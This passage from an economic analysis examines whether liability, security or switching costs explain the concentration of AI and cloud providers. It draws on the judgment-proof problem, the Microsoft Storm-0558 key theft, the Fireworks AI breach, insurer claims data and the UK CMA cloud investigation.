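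In December 2026 the SEC addressed the source of the demand with its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which still requires an adviser who votes a client's shares to act in the client's best interest. But if the client gives informed consent, the two can agree that the adviser will vote only on certain matters, or not at all, as Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. A fund can also copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote, or let its own investors choose. At Vanguard, a large fund manager, 507,000 investors were choosing a voting policy by July 2026, up from 82,000 a year earlier.

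SEC chair Paul Atkins added that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). The guidance is too recent to have affected market shares. If the two firms now lose clients, the duty to vote will have mattered more than the safe harbour.

### The judgment-proof problem

Liability can also favour suppliers with very few assets. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter one whose assets are worth much less than the harm it could cause. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this problem in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

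In an invented example, a factory process has a 10% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. Safety equipment costing $2 million a year would cut the chance to 2%, preventing $4 million of expected harm a year. A company with $1 billion in assets would buy the equipment because it would have to pay for the harm. A company with $5 million in assets can lose at most $5 million, so the equipment would reduce its expected losses by only $400,000 a year, and it would not buy it. Only a company with more than $25 million at stake would.

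The small company also expects to pay only $500,000 a year to run the process, while the large company pays $3 million in equipment and expected damages. The large company can therefore save money by closing its own process and buying the finished part. If it does, expected harm rises from $1 million a year to $5 million, and the victims can expect to recover only a tenth of that.

Later theory qualified this account because victims cannot claim money in a bankruptcy that the company has already spent on safety. A company that expects to fail may treat such spending as partly free. In the example, this effect is far too small to make the small company buy the equipment.

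### Ringleb and Wiggins

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this shift in American industry by studying workplace hazards that cause disease long after exposure. The damages can be enormous, and the delay gives a small company years to close or give away its assets before anyone sues. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. They estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the whole American economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

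That is a very large effect, but a count of firms is indirect evidence for it, because the count does not show that large companies moved their dangerous work to small new ones. Small companies can enter a hazardous industry after liability rises even if every company in it can pay its debts, for example because the new costs make smaller plants more efficient. Rausser nevertheless considered the evidence for such restructuring compelling. His grant summary said that large firms either put hazardous processes into separate subsidiaries or bought from outside suppliers, and that both were typically short of capital.

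*Accidents Waiting to Happen* tested how strict liability for toxic waste affected pollution. American states adopted it at different times, so the study could compare accidental releases across states and years. After accounting for the possibility that states with more accidents were more likely to adopt strict liability, the study found that it made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

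The effect also depends on the chemical. In states with strict liability, small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. For halogenated solvents, strict liability explained nothing beyond what the number and type of factories already explained. The evidence that small firms take more risks when they are sheltered from liability is therefore stronger than the evidence that liability increases the number of small firms.

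### When sellers leave

Lawsuits can also concentrate a market by driving out sellers, as happened with the American vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP). The Supreme Court recounted the episode in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine lawsuits in total against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

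In 1986, Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which shields manufacturers from many lawsuits. Families now claim first from a public fund, financed by a tax on each dose, without having to prove fault. The act probably kept the remaining suppliers in business, but manufacturers continued to leave the wider vaccine market, where profits were low compared with other drugs. Lawsuits were therefore one of several causes of concentration.

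Insurers can leave as well. By 1983 at least a dozen American insurers covered pollution, and more than 40 others shared the risk through a pool, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*. By the end of 1984 about eight were left worldwide, and only two of them covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. Companies with dangerous plants could no longer rely on insurance to make up for having few assets.

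### Who answers to the victim

Much depends on whether outsourcing the work also frees the buyer from liability. A fund manager who follows a credit rating still answers to clients for losses and needs to show that the decision was careful, which favours rating agencies that are well known or accepted by the regulator. A buyer who is still liable may also want a supplier rich enough to share the cost of a claim, which is the attraction of the large AI providers' copyright indemnities.

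When a manufacturer buys a part instead of making it, workers who fall ill from the process are the supplier's employees, so their claims are against the supplier. The manufacturer doesn't need a reputable supplier, and one with few assets will charge less. Outsourcing avoids liability best when harm takes decades to appear, because the supplier may be gone by then.

A regulator's approval concentrates a market most when few suppliers can get it. In 2000, only three credit rating agencies had regulatory recognition, and they issued nearly all ratings. Insurers can now choose from more agencies, and the smaller ones supply most of their private ratings. Similarly, small AI companies joined the American government's list of approved cloud services once FedRAMP made approval quicker and cheaper. But approval alone does not win customers, as Egan-Jones found when it offered proxy advice.

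### What this implies for AI

These cases involve different products and laws, so applying them to AI is an inference. A bank that sends AI-written letters to its borrowers is in the same position as the fund manager. The borrowers can sue the bank no matter who built the model, so the bank has reason to want a supplier whose name makes the choice easy to defend, one with the right documents, or one that can pay damages.

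The bank could get closer to the manufacturer's position by selling the overdue loans to a small collection company. That company would run its own model, send letters in its own name, and face most claims over wrong balances. If it had few assets, the borrowers might recover little. Regulators could still ask how the bank chose the buyer, and wrong balances come to light within months, so the collector would have less time to shut down before claims arrive.

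The large model developers may benefit from a similar arrangement without planning it. A developer sells model access to a thinly funded company that builds an application for medical advice or debt collection. The standard terms make that company responsible for the accuracy of the output, and an injured user will usually sue the company that sold the application. The developer collects fees from thousands of these businesses while bearing little of the risk. Liability could then spread applications across many small companies while a few developers still supplied the models. The new EU product liability rules weaken the arrangement for the harms they cover, because they can also make the model developer liable.

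Small application companies have reasons to exist besides avoiding liability, since building on someone else's model is cheap and investors are keen to fund them. If liability also matters, thinly funded companies should be more common where mistakes do the most damage, such as medical advice, than in low-risk work such as marketing copy.

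## Are the large providers more secure?

A buyer may choose a large provider because it is better at keeping attackers out, rather than to avoid liability or blame. If so, some of the buying that looks like self-protection reflects good judgement about security.

### What size can buy

Security has high fixed costs. Keeping one person on watch for intruders day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs, not counting holiday cover. The small debt-collection company on the bank's shortlist probably can't spare four people. A cloud company can hire hundreds of specialists, put guards on its buildings and spread the cost over millions of customers.

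Large providers can also repair flaws faster. When someone finds a flaw in software that companies run on their own servers, each company has to install the fix, and attackers look for the ones that haven't. A cloud provider installs the fix on its own machines, and every customer benefits at once.

Large providers have some defences that few customers, including hospitals and banks, could design themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts set up by the US government to investigate major cyber incidents, describes several in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). After hackers from China broke into Google in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to record every login token it issues, wherever possible, so that it can reject forged ones. Amazon's cloud requires a separate signature for each request, and the signature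 authorises only that one action.

A large bank with its own security team gains less from a provider's security skill than a small company does. That skill also does little for the part of security that stays with the customer. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 in which criminals hijacked a company's access to AI models, usually by stealing its credentials. The fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

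### Hospitals that moved to the cloud

A good test would compare the change in breaches at organisations that moved to the cloud with the change over the same period at similar organisations that didn't. American hospitals are useful here because they must by law report large breaches of patient data.

Menon, Jung and Ngac (2024), in *Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare*, used records of hospitals' technology and breaches from 2011 to 2017. They found, preliminarily, that hospitals that adopted cloud applications were less likely to suffer a breach. But better-run hospitals may have adopted the cloud sooner, which could explain the result. Menon and colleagues tried to correct for this with a control function, which estimates what led each hospital to adopt and uses the unexplained part of that decision to account for hidden differences between hospitals.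 This method usually needs a factor that affected breaches only through adoption, which is hard to find.

Hospitals that moved their data storage to the cloud seem to have had more breaches at first, both from outsiders and from staff mistakes. The extra outside attacks faded over time, and in the long run staff mistakes exposed less data. A comparison made in the first year could therefore give the opposite result from one made five years later.

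Breach records count only the breaches that someone noticed, so an organisation that watches its systems closely can look worse than one that doesn't. This may help explain two odd results. Roddel (2018), in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, described research in which hospitals that used more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021), in *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, found that security spending reduced breaches at hospitals that used less digital technology and increased them at highly digital ones. The extra products may have helped hospitals detect more breaches, or made their systems harder to run. Either way, the number of security products an organisation uses is poor evidence of how secure it is.

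### What insurers pay for

Companies that sell insurance against cyberattacks know which customers file claims and can often detect what software they use. Two of them, Coalition and At-Bay, have published comparisons of claims by software. Coalition's *Cyber Insurance Claims Frequency and Severity Both Increased For Businesses* (2023) covers the first half of that year. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) draws on more than 100,000 policy years from 2021 to early 2025. A VPN lets staff reach a company's network from outside, and Exchange is Microsoft's email server.

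| Insurer | Businesses using | Compared with businesses using | Likelihood of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Exchange on their own servers | Google Workspace | Nearly 3 times |
| Coalition | Microsoft 365, the cloud service | Google Workspace | More than twice |
| At-Bay | A VPN on their own equipment | A cloud VPN or none | Nearly 4 times, for ransomware |
| At-Bay | Cisco or Citrix SSL VPNs | No VPN detected | Nearly 7 times, for ransomware |

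Self-hosting does worse in each comparison, but the gap between Microsoft's and Google's clouds is larger than the gap between Microsoft's cloud and a company's own server. Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters* reports 133% more risk with Microsoft 365 than with Google. On Coalition's figures, using Microsoft 365 instead of an Exchange server was associated with about a fifth fewer claims, and using Google instead of Microsoft 365 with more than half fewer. The choice of large provider therefore matters to a buyer who wants security.

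The gaps are smaller in absolute terms. At-Bay's email claims frequency in the same Dark Reading article was 0.14% for Microsoft 365 and 0.07% for Google Workspace, a difference of seven claims per 10,000 businesses. Coalition's release also lists the benefit of Google Workspace as only 25% for payment fraud and email compromise and 10% for ransomware. Those figures are hard to reconcile with "more than twice as likely", and the release contains no explanation for the discrepancy.

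The businesses being compared may also differ. At-Bay found that companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million had more than three times the email claims of those under $25 million. Suppose large companies claim three times as often as small ones, whichever email service they use. If 60% of Microsoft's customers are large and 10% of Google's are, Microsoft's customers will claim about 1.8 times as often (2.2 times the small-company rate against 1.2 times), even though the two services are equally secure. These percentages are invented, but a much smaller imbalance would also distort the comparison.

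Both insurers have a commercial interest in security tools. At-Bay concluded that professionally managed detection was the most effective control against ransomware, and it sells that service. Its *Ranking Email Security Solutions* put Google Workspace first, and Google hosts the report on its Workspace site. But an insurer that misjudges these risks loses money on claims. At-Bay estimated that a typical company could have saved as much as 50% on its premium by using the best email product in its category, and Coalition published Andersen (2025), *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange*. Insurers' interest in selling tools doesn't obviously explain why they would prefer cloud email to self-hosted email, so their comparison of the two is probably the most reliable part of their evidence.

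A famous name may not be a sign of security. Cisco is about as defensible a purchase as a network manager can make, but Coalition found that businesses with one type of Cisco device exposed to the internet were nearly five times more likely to make an insurance claim in 2023, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *More than half of cyber insurance claims originate in the email inbox*. Attackers may concentrate on products that many companies use, which would make popularity a source of risk.

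Claims data also miss some of the worst failures. A government whose email a foreign spy reads may never file a claim.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 this happened to customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email. When someone logs in to such a service, a central system issues a token, a digital pass signed with the provider's secret key. The email server checks the signature and lets the holder in. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make passes for other people's accounts without their passwords.

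A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board identified several mistakes that made the key so useful:

- Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was replacing such keys by hand, and stopped after the process caused a large outage that year. It had no alert to tell staff that an old key was still active.
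- The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open the accounts of companies and governments too.
- Microsoft did not check tokens against a record of those it had issued, so its systems accepted the forgeries.

The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone, and its victims included the Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China.

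The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed. Its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that monitored a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. British victims did not have it, which made it harder for investigators to check what had happened to them. The State Department called Microsoft on 16 June, and Microsoft cancelled the key eight days later, which closed that route for every customer at once.

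Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key and had confirmed none of them when the Board finished its work. In September 2023 it had nevertheless told the public that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no such file and told the Board so in November, but it corrected the public account only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board replied that customers had needed the facts to judge their own risk.

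The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It was also troubled that a different group, which the US government has tied to Russian intelligence, had since broken into Microsoft's corporate email.

The case is strong evidence that large providers are not equally secure. Each safeguard on the Board's list of recommended practices was already in use at one or more major cloud companies, and the Board found that each would have helped prevent, limit or detect this attack. The case is weaker evidence for self-hosting. A stolen Microsoft key would not have compromised a department running its own email server, but that department would have had fewer specialists and slower repairs against the same experienced attackers. The State Department did best by using a large provider and having staff who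 didn't take that provider's security on trust.

### What Microsoft has done since

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and by the time of the Board's report it had also stopped charging extra for detailed logs. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) dates the most relevant repair to September 2024, when the company announced that it had moved its signing keys into specially protected hardware and software and was replacing them automatically.

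Progress on the rest has been slower. In April 2025, five of the programme's 28 objectives were near completion and eleven others had made significant progress, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three near completion and twelve with significant progress. If there are still 28 objectives, ten remain further behind. Microsoft sets the objectives and grades its own progress, so the counts are better evidence of effort than of security.

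### Fireworks

Fireworks AI, founded in 2022, runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that criminals had stolen account information and secrets, the digital keys that give one system access to another. Later that month attackers reached its development machines through a cloud company that hosted them, and took billing records and datasets, as Greig reported.

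The damage spread to companies that had given Fireworks access to their own systems. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, traced three of them:

- An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not go off.
- The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its AI agents. Passwords and other credentials in those records led to a tampered extension on Cursor's marketplace.
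- Notion, which makes workplace software, found that the exposed data included customers' conversations with its AI. The attackers got transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Notion had used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models. A company that runs such a model on its own servers doesn't share its data with a model host, but one that hires a host is exposed to the host's security weaknesses as well as its own.

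One breach each at Microsoft and Fireworks can't establish which company is more likely to have the next one, so the Fireworks case isn't by itself a reason to choose Microsoft over a smaller company. The breaches do differ in reach, which matters for concentration. The stolen Microsoft key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world, and Fireworks has nothing with that reach.

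### What a buyer can see

A customer would have found it very hard to spot these weaknesses in advance. Many providers offer *Zero Data Retention*, a promise not to store what customers send to a model. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of whether hosts kept such promises, and HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, led the test. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and passwords as bait. Each link or password went to only one place, so if anyone used it, Dragos knew which prompt that person had read.

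Attackers had been stealing data from three hosting companies, in one case since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Some of the stolen prompts carried the Zero Data Retention setting. In the largest breach, the thief took every bait prompt sent during a few short periods in October. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped the three companies. A Chinese AI laboratory also opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked as not to be kept. It also received prompts sent to American companies that resell its models.

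Dragos, which sells security, could detect only thieves who tried to use the bait they stole, so the count of three is a minimum. The test shows that a customer who read the privacy terms and chose the strictest setting could still lose data without finding out. It doesn't show that large hosts are safer. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request.

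Large providers are hard to inspect in other ways. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that cloud companies do not always disclose flaws in their systems when customers don't need to do anything to fix them. This saves customers work but prevents them from comparing how often each provider makes serious mistakes. Even the federal reviewers of Microsoft's GCC High could not get the diagrams they wanted, and private buyers have less power to demand them. Most buyers therefore rely on certificates, contracts and reputation, as the firms in the latest British survey did.

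### Why a provider might spend too little

Schneier and Herr (2021), in *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security*, argue that competition doesn't correct this. Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and wrote the essay with Trey Herr. They make three main points:

1. Customers bear most of the losses from a breach. Providers seldom lose many customers afterwards, and any fall in their share price is small and temporary.
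2. Providers publish a great deal about security but little about the trade-offs in their designs, so customers can't tell which threats a service can withstand.
3. Cloud systems are so complex that customers can't work out how a provider's weaknesses will affect their own networks.

Economists call this a lemons market, after the slang for a bad used car. Suppose a provider could spend $5 more per customer on security and prevent $20 of expected losses. Customers would pay the extra $5 if they could see the difference, but if they can't, they buy the cheaper service, and the careful provider has to absorb the cost or cut the spending.

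A commenter on Schneier and Herr's essay objected that Amazon and Microsoft have strong reasons to protect their platforms, and that breaches on Amazon's cloud generally came from customers' own mistakes. The commenter thought the real problem was the many companies selling finished software, some of which kept no security logs. The objection is fair, because Schneier and Herr's argument applies at least as well to small sellers, who have less reputation to lose. Their argument suggests that providers of every size underinvest in security, so it doesn't show which size is safer.

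### Who bears the loss

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, gives the best-known example of how liability affects security. When an American bank customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that British banks grew careless and suffered an epidemic of fraud. American banks spent less on security but used the money more effectively and had much less fraud.

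A British bank that could leave fraud losses with its customers had less reason to prevent them, much like the small factory owner who would not buy safety equipment. The countries' banks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the liability rule, but it fits the principle that whoever bears a loss has the most reason to prevent it.

AI and cloud customers are mostly in the same position as the British bank customer. In the earlier example of a misread contract, the provider's liability cap limited its share of the loss to 4%. A provider's size can partly make up for this. Suppose a defence costs a provider $10 million a year and prevents $50 of expected losses per customer, of which the provider bears 4%, or $2. With one million customers, the provider would save only $2 million, so it doesn't buy the defence, although customers would have gained $48 million.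 With six million customers, it would save $12 million, so it buys the defence. A large provider can therefore be safer than a small one under the same weak contract, but less safe than it would be if it paid for all the harm.

### Three buyers who look alike

Three banks might buy from the same kind of large provider and tell their boards that they chose it for security, even though each has a different reason for its choice. The difference would show only when circumstances changed.

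| The bank's situation | If a lesser-known rival proved safer | If managers no longer feared blame |
|---|---|---|
| The provider is safer, and the bank chose it for that reason | The bank would move if the gain was worth the cost | Nothing would change |
| The provider is safer, but the bank chose it because the choice was easy to defend | The bank would stay | The bank might buy elsewhere and become less secure |
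| The provider is no safer, and the bank chose it for its name | The bank would stay | The bank might buy elsewhere at no cost to security |

In the middle row, a bank makes the right choice for a bad reason, so a reform that reduced blame might leave it worse off. But the bank isn't checking the provider's standards, so its choice would stay right only as long as the provider kept them up. A bank in the bottom row may have sincerely mistaken a good reputation for good security.

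The evidence on email suggests that a small business usually becomes safer when it moves from its own Exchange server to a large cloud, whatever its reason for moving. It's much harder to say the same about a large bank, or about choosing a famous AI model over a lesser-known one, because none of these breach or claims figures compare AI models.

Customers' reactions to bad news should help to separate the three cases, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Schneier and Herr observe that customers rarely leave after a breach. That fits customers who chose a provider because the choice was easy to defend, but it fits equally well with customers who want to leave and can't. Notion stopped using Fireworks within days, and OpenRouter dropped its three hosts, but both could easily send the work elsewhere and neither was leaving a well-known provider. It would be fairer to study organisations choosing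 hosted email for the first time, since they have little to move. If they were as likely to choose Microsoft after the Board's report as before it, despite knowing what it had found, they probably didn't base their choice on security.

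## What else explains the concentration?

Some customers stay with a provider because leaving costs too much. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gathered some of the best evidence of this in an investigation of cloud services that ended in July 2025. The CMA was investigating harm to competition, but its findings on prices, contracts and software explain much of the concentration in cloud services without reference to liability avoidance.

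### The British cloud investigation

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). The CMA separated infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) from platform services (tools for building and running applications on that infrastructure). It published 2024 market shares as ranges for the UK and the European Economic Area combined.

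| | Infrastructure | Platform services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40%, up since 2020 | 20–30%, slightly up |
| AWS | 30–40%, down since 2020 | 10–20%, stable |
| Google | 5–10%, up since 2020 | 5–10%, up since 2020 |

Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. Profits like that should attract rivals, so something was keeping rivals out or keeping them small.

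Fewer than 1% of customers switched cloud provider each year. At 1% a year, about 90% of customers would still be with their original provider after a decade. The rate could be this low because customers can't afford to leave, because they are satisfied, or because managers would rather not have to justify a move.

The cost of leaving can't be the whole explanation, because the CMA's data on new customers, who have little to move, also suggested that Microsoft and AWS would keep their lead. Blame avoidance could be part of what draws new customers to the leaders, along with price, the range of services, and the software they already own.

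### What makes leaving expensive

Cloud companies charge *egress fees* for moving data out of their systems. The CMA found that these fees discourage customers from switching or using several clouds, and that they most affect smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data.

Egress fees can also influence which AI a company buys. Suppose a company keeps its records with cloud A and wants to process 50 terabytes of them each month with a model on cloud B. At an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, it would pay A $2,500 a month, or $30,000 a year, to transfer the data, on top of B's charges. It could avoid the fee by using a model that runs on A.

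The technical barriers are probably larger. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, so an application written for one may need rewriting for another. A customer's engineers also often know only one cloud. Many customers told the CMA's investigators, in effect, that moving wasn't worth the trouble.

AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, although the CMA expects it to matter more. A company that buys a model through its existing cloud account may therefore be following a choice it made for other reasons, perhaps years earlier, and those reasons would also explain where it buys AI.

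The CMA concluded that two practices often suspected of causing concentration were not harming competition at the time. Large providers offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a set sum, but rivals could profitably compete against these. Large providers also give new customers *credits*, which pay for a certain amount of free use, but these were not yet large or broad enough to do much harm.

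### Microsoft's software licences

Many companies run Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database on rented machines, either in Microsoft's own cloud, Azure, or in a rival's. The CMA found that the wholesale price Microsoft charged AWS and Google for some of these products could be higher than the retail price it charged some of its own cloud customers.

Suppose, for illustration, that Microsoft charges an Azure customer $100 for software and $100 for computing. If it charges AWS $120 for the same software, AWS must sell its computing for $80 to match the total, so it could lose the sale even if it were the more efficient cloud company. Microsoft also withheld some products from AWS and Google altogether, and in most cases customers could not use licences they already owned on those clouds.

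Customers used some of the products so much more on Azure than on rival clouds that the CMA attributed at least part of the difference to the licensing. AWS and Microsoft both criticised the investigation's findings, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*.

Licensing may be one reason traditional institutions in the Cambridge survey favoured Azure. A bank manager who picks Azure to avoid a higher software bill may seem to be choosing it because it is a safe name.

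Bundling could do the same for AI applications. Microsoft puts its Copilot assistant inside office software that most large organisations already use. The CMA plans to investigate whether customers can freely choose other AI tools and whether Copilot's rivals compete on equal terms (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*).

### New rules on leaving

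The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS *strategic market status*, which would let it impose rules on each company. In March 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary steps from both. According to its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), they agreed to drop egress fees for British customers who switch, lower them for customers who use several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, so it decided to investigate Microsoft's business software.

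That investigation led to a proposal in October to designate Microsoft. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. Further work could follow in areas including cloud licensing, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026).

The EU has gone further on fees. From 12 January 2027, its Data Act bars cloud providers from charging customers for switching, including for taking out their data. *EU cloud switching fees end in January* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that customers will still pay ordinary service fees and their internal migration costs. If a customer uses two clouds side by side, Article 34 of the act also lets a provider keep charging for data transfers, up to what the transfers cost the provider. Customers can end a contract early to switch, whatever its terms, but according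 to DLA Piper (2025), providers can still charge an early termination penalty if they disclosed it beforehand.

The ban's effect depends on what share of the switching cost is egress fees. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on cloud services, a rival would charge £900,000, and moving would cost £500,000, including £30,000 in egress fees. The move would pay for itself in five years with the fees and 4.7 years without them. If AI coding agents also halved the remaining £470,000, that would fall to under two and a half years. The CMA expects such agents to reduce the engineering effort "at least to a degree".

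Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, likewise argue that ending egress fees will do little and that lawmakers should target product bundles. Some early evidence supports their view. By March 2024, Microsoft had announced free data transfers for customers leaving Azure, and Google chose a 60-day window for its free switching programme to fit the Data Act, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. In its final decision, the CMA still put switching below 1% a year, although some of the underlying data may predate the programmes.

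### Scale, training costs and quality

A cloud company has to spend heavily on data centres and networks before it can sell anything, and it could not recover most of that money if it left the market. The CMA also found that larger providers had lower average costs. A small cloud company therefore has to charge more or accept less profit, even if buyers have no preference for well-known providers.

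Model developers also pay most of their costs up front. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a leading model up to date costs $2 billion a year, and that buyers together pay $10 billion a year more than the models cost to run. At most five developers could cover their costs. If the cost of keeping up rose to $5 billion a year, only two could. Rising costs can therefore shrink a market to a few leaders even if what buyers want doesn't change.

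High training costs seem to limit the number of leading models more than the number of good ones. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described Chinese developers that bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. Federal investigators say the same developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy some of their abilities. Copying a leading model is presumably much cheaper than building a better one.

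Trailing developers can be only months behind the leaders. An American developer reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month gap matters to a company that needs the best model for difficult programming or research, but much less to a bank that wants accurate letters about missed payments. Model quality therefore explains concentration better for hard tasks than for routine ones.

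### Fewer suppliers on purpose

Some companies deliberately reduce their number of suppliers. The research company Gartner found a few years ago that many were concentrating on a "handful of strategic providers" to simplify their systems, cut costs and cope with changing skill requirements, according to IT Pro's *Harmful effects of “cloud concentration” now a key concern for IT leaders*.

Using fewer suppliers saves money if each one brings a fixed cost. If a bank spends £50,000 a year vetting and managing each supplier, cutting ten to three would save £350,000 a year. The remaining three would probably be large companies that sell many services. Part of that cost comes from regulation, so this explanation overlaps with the effects of compliance checks. But unregulated companies also have to train staff on each product and connect it to the others.

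The companies knew the danger of depending on one cloud provider, which was among the top five emerging risks in the same research for the second quarter in a row. If those managers were mainly trying to avoid blame, they did so by accepting a risk that they and their colleagues had already put in writing.

### Companies that choose models without an indemnity

The strongest evidence against a general liability motive is that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models. The House committees found that startups and large companies were choosing these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the previous year, and the best American open-weight model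 ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

The committees examined three companies:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
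- Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer worked it out.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. They therefore have no indemnity from the developers, but Airbnb was still willing to use a Chinese model with its customers.

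The price difference can outweigh the missing indemnity. The newsletter Memorandum compared DeepSeek's R1 model, at about $0.55 per million input tokens (word fragments), with comparable OpenAI models at more than $15. A company that sends ten billion tokens a year would pay about $5,500 for R1 and more than $150,000 for the OpenAI models. For the $5 million copyright claim in the earlier example, the indemnity alone would justify the extra cost only if the chance of such a claim were above about 2.9% a year. R1 dates from early 2025, so the price gap between current models may be different.

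The committees' chairmen regard the trend as a security threat, and they picked three companies that fit their concern. The download figures also include hobbyists and people who never put a model to use. But the companies' own documents and briefings support the account of why they bought, and other evidence is consistent with it. Memorandum also reported that Chinese open models' share of queries on OpenRouter had grown from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. The investor Martin Casado estimated that when an American startup pitches a product built on open-weight models, there is about an 80% chance that the models are Chinese. His estimate doesn't cover startups that use closed models.

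All of these are technology companies or the developers who use OpenRouter, and none answers to a banking supervisor, so they may be the buyers with the least reason to care about a defensible choice. But Airbnb and DoorDash are large public companies with lawyers and boards, and they should have been reluctant to use these models if liability avoidance were the main cause of concentration throughout the economy.

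*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who thinks companies "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The House Homeland Security Committee cites telephone equipment as a precedent. After a congressional warning in 2012 about the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, American carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was affordable and worked. Most of those carriers were small and rural, though. Larger ones may have feared the criticism more, or may have been able to pay for other equipment.

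### Several models, one cloud

Financial firms in the Cambridge survey could name every provider they use, so adding up the providers' percentages and dividing by 100 gives a rough average number of providers per firm.

| Average number of providers per firm | All firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers (of ten) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
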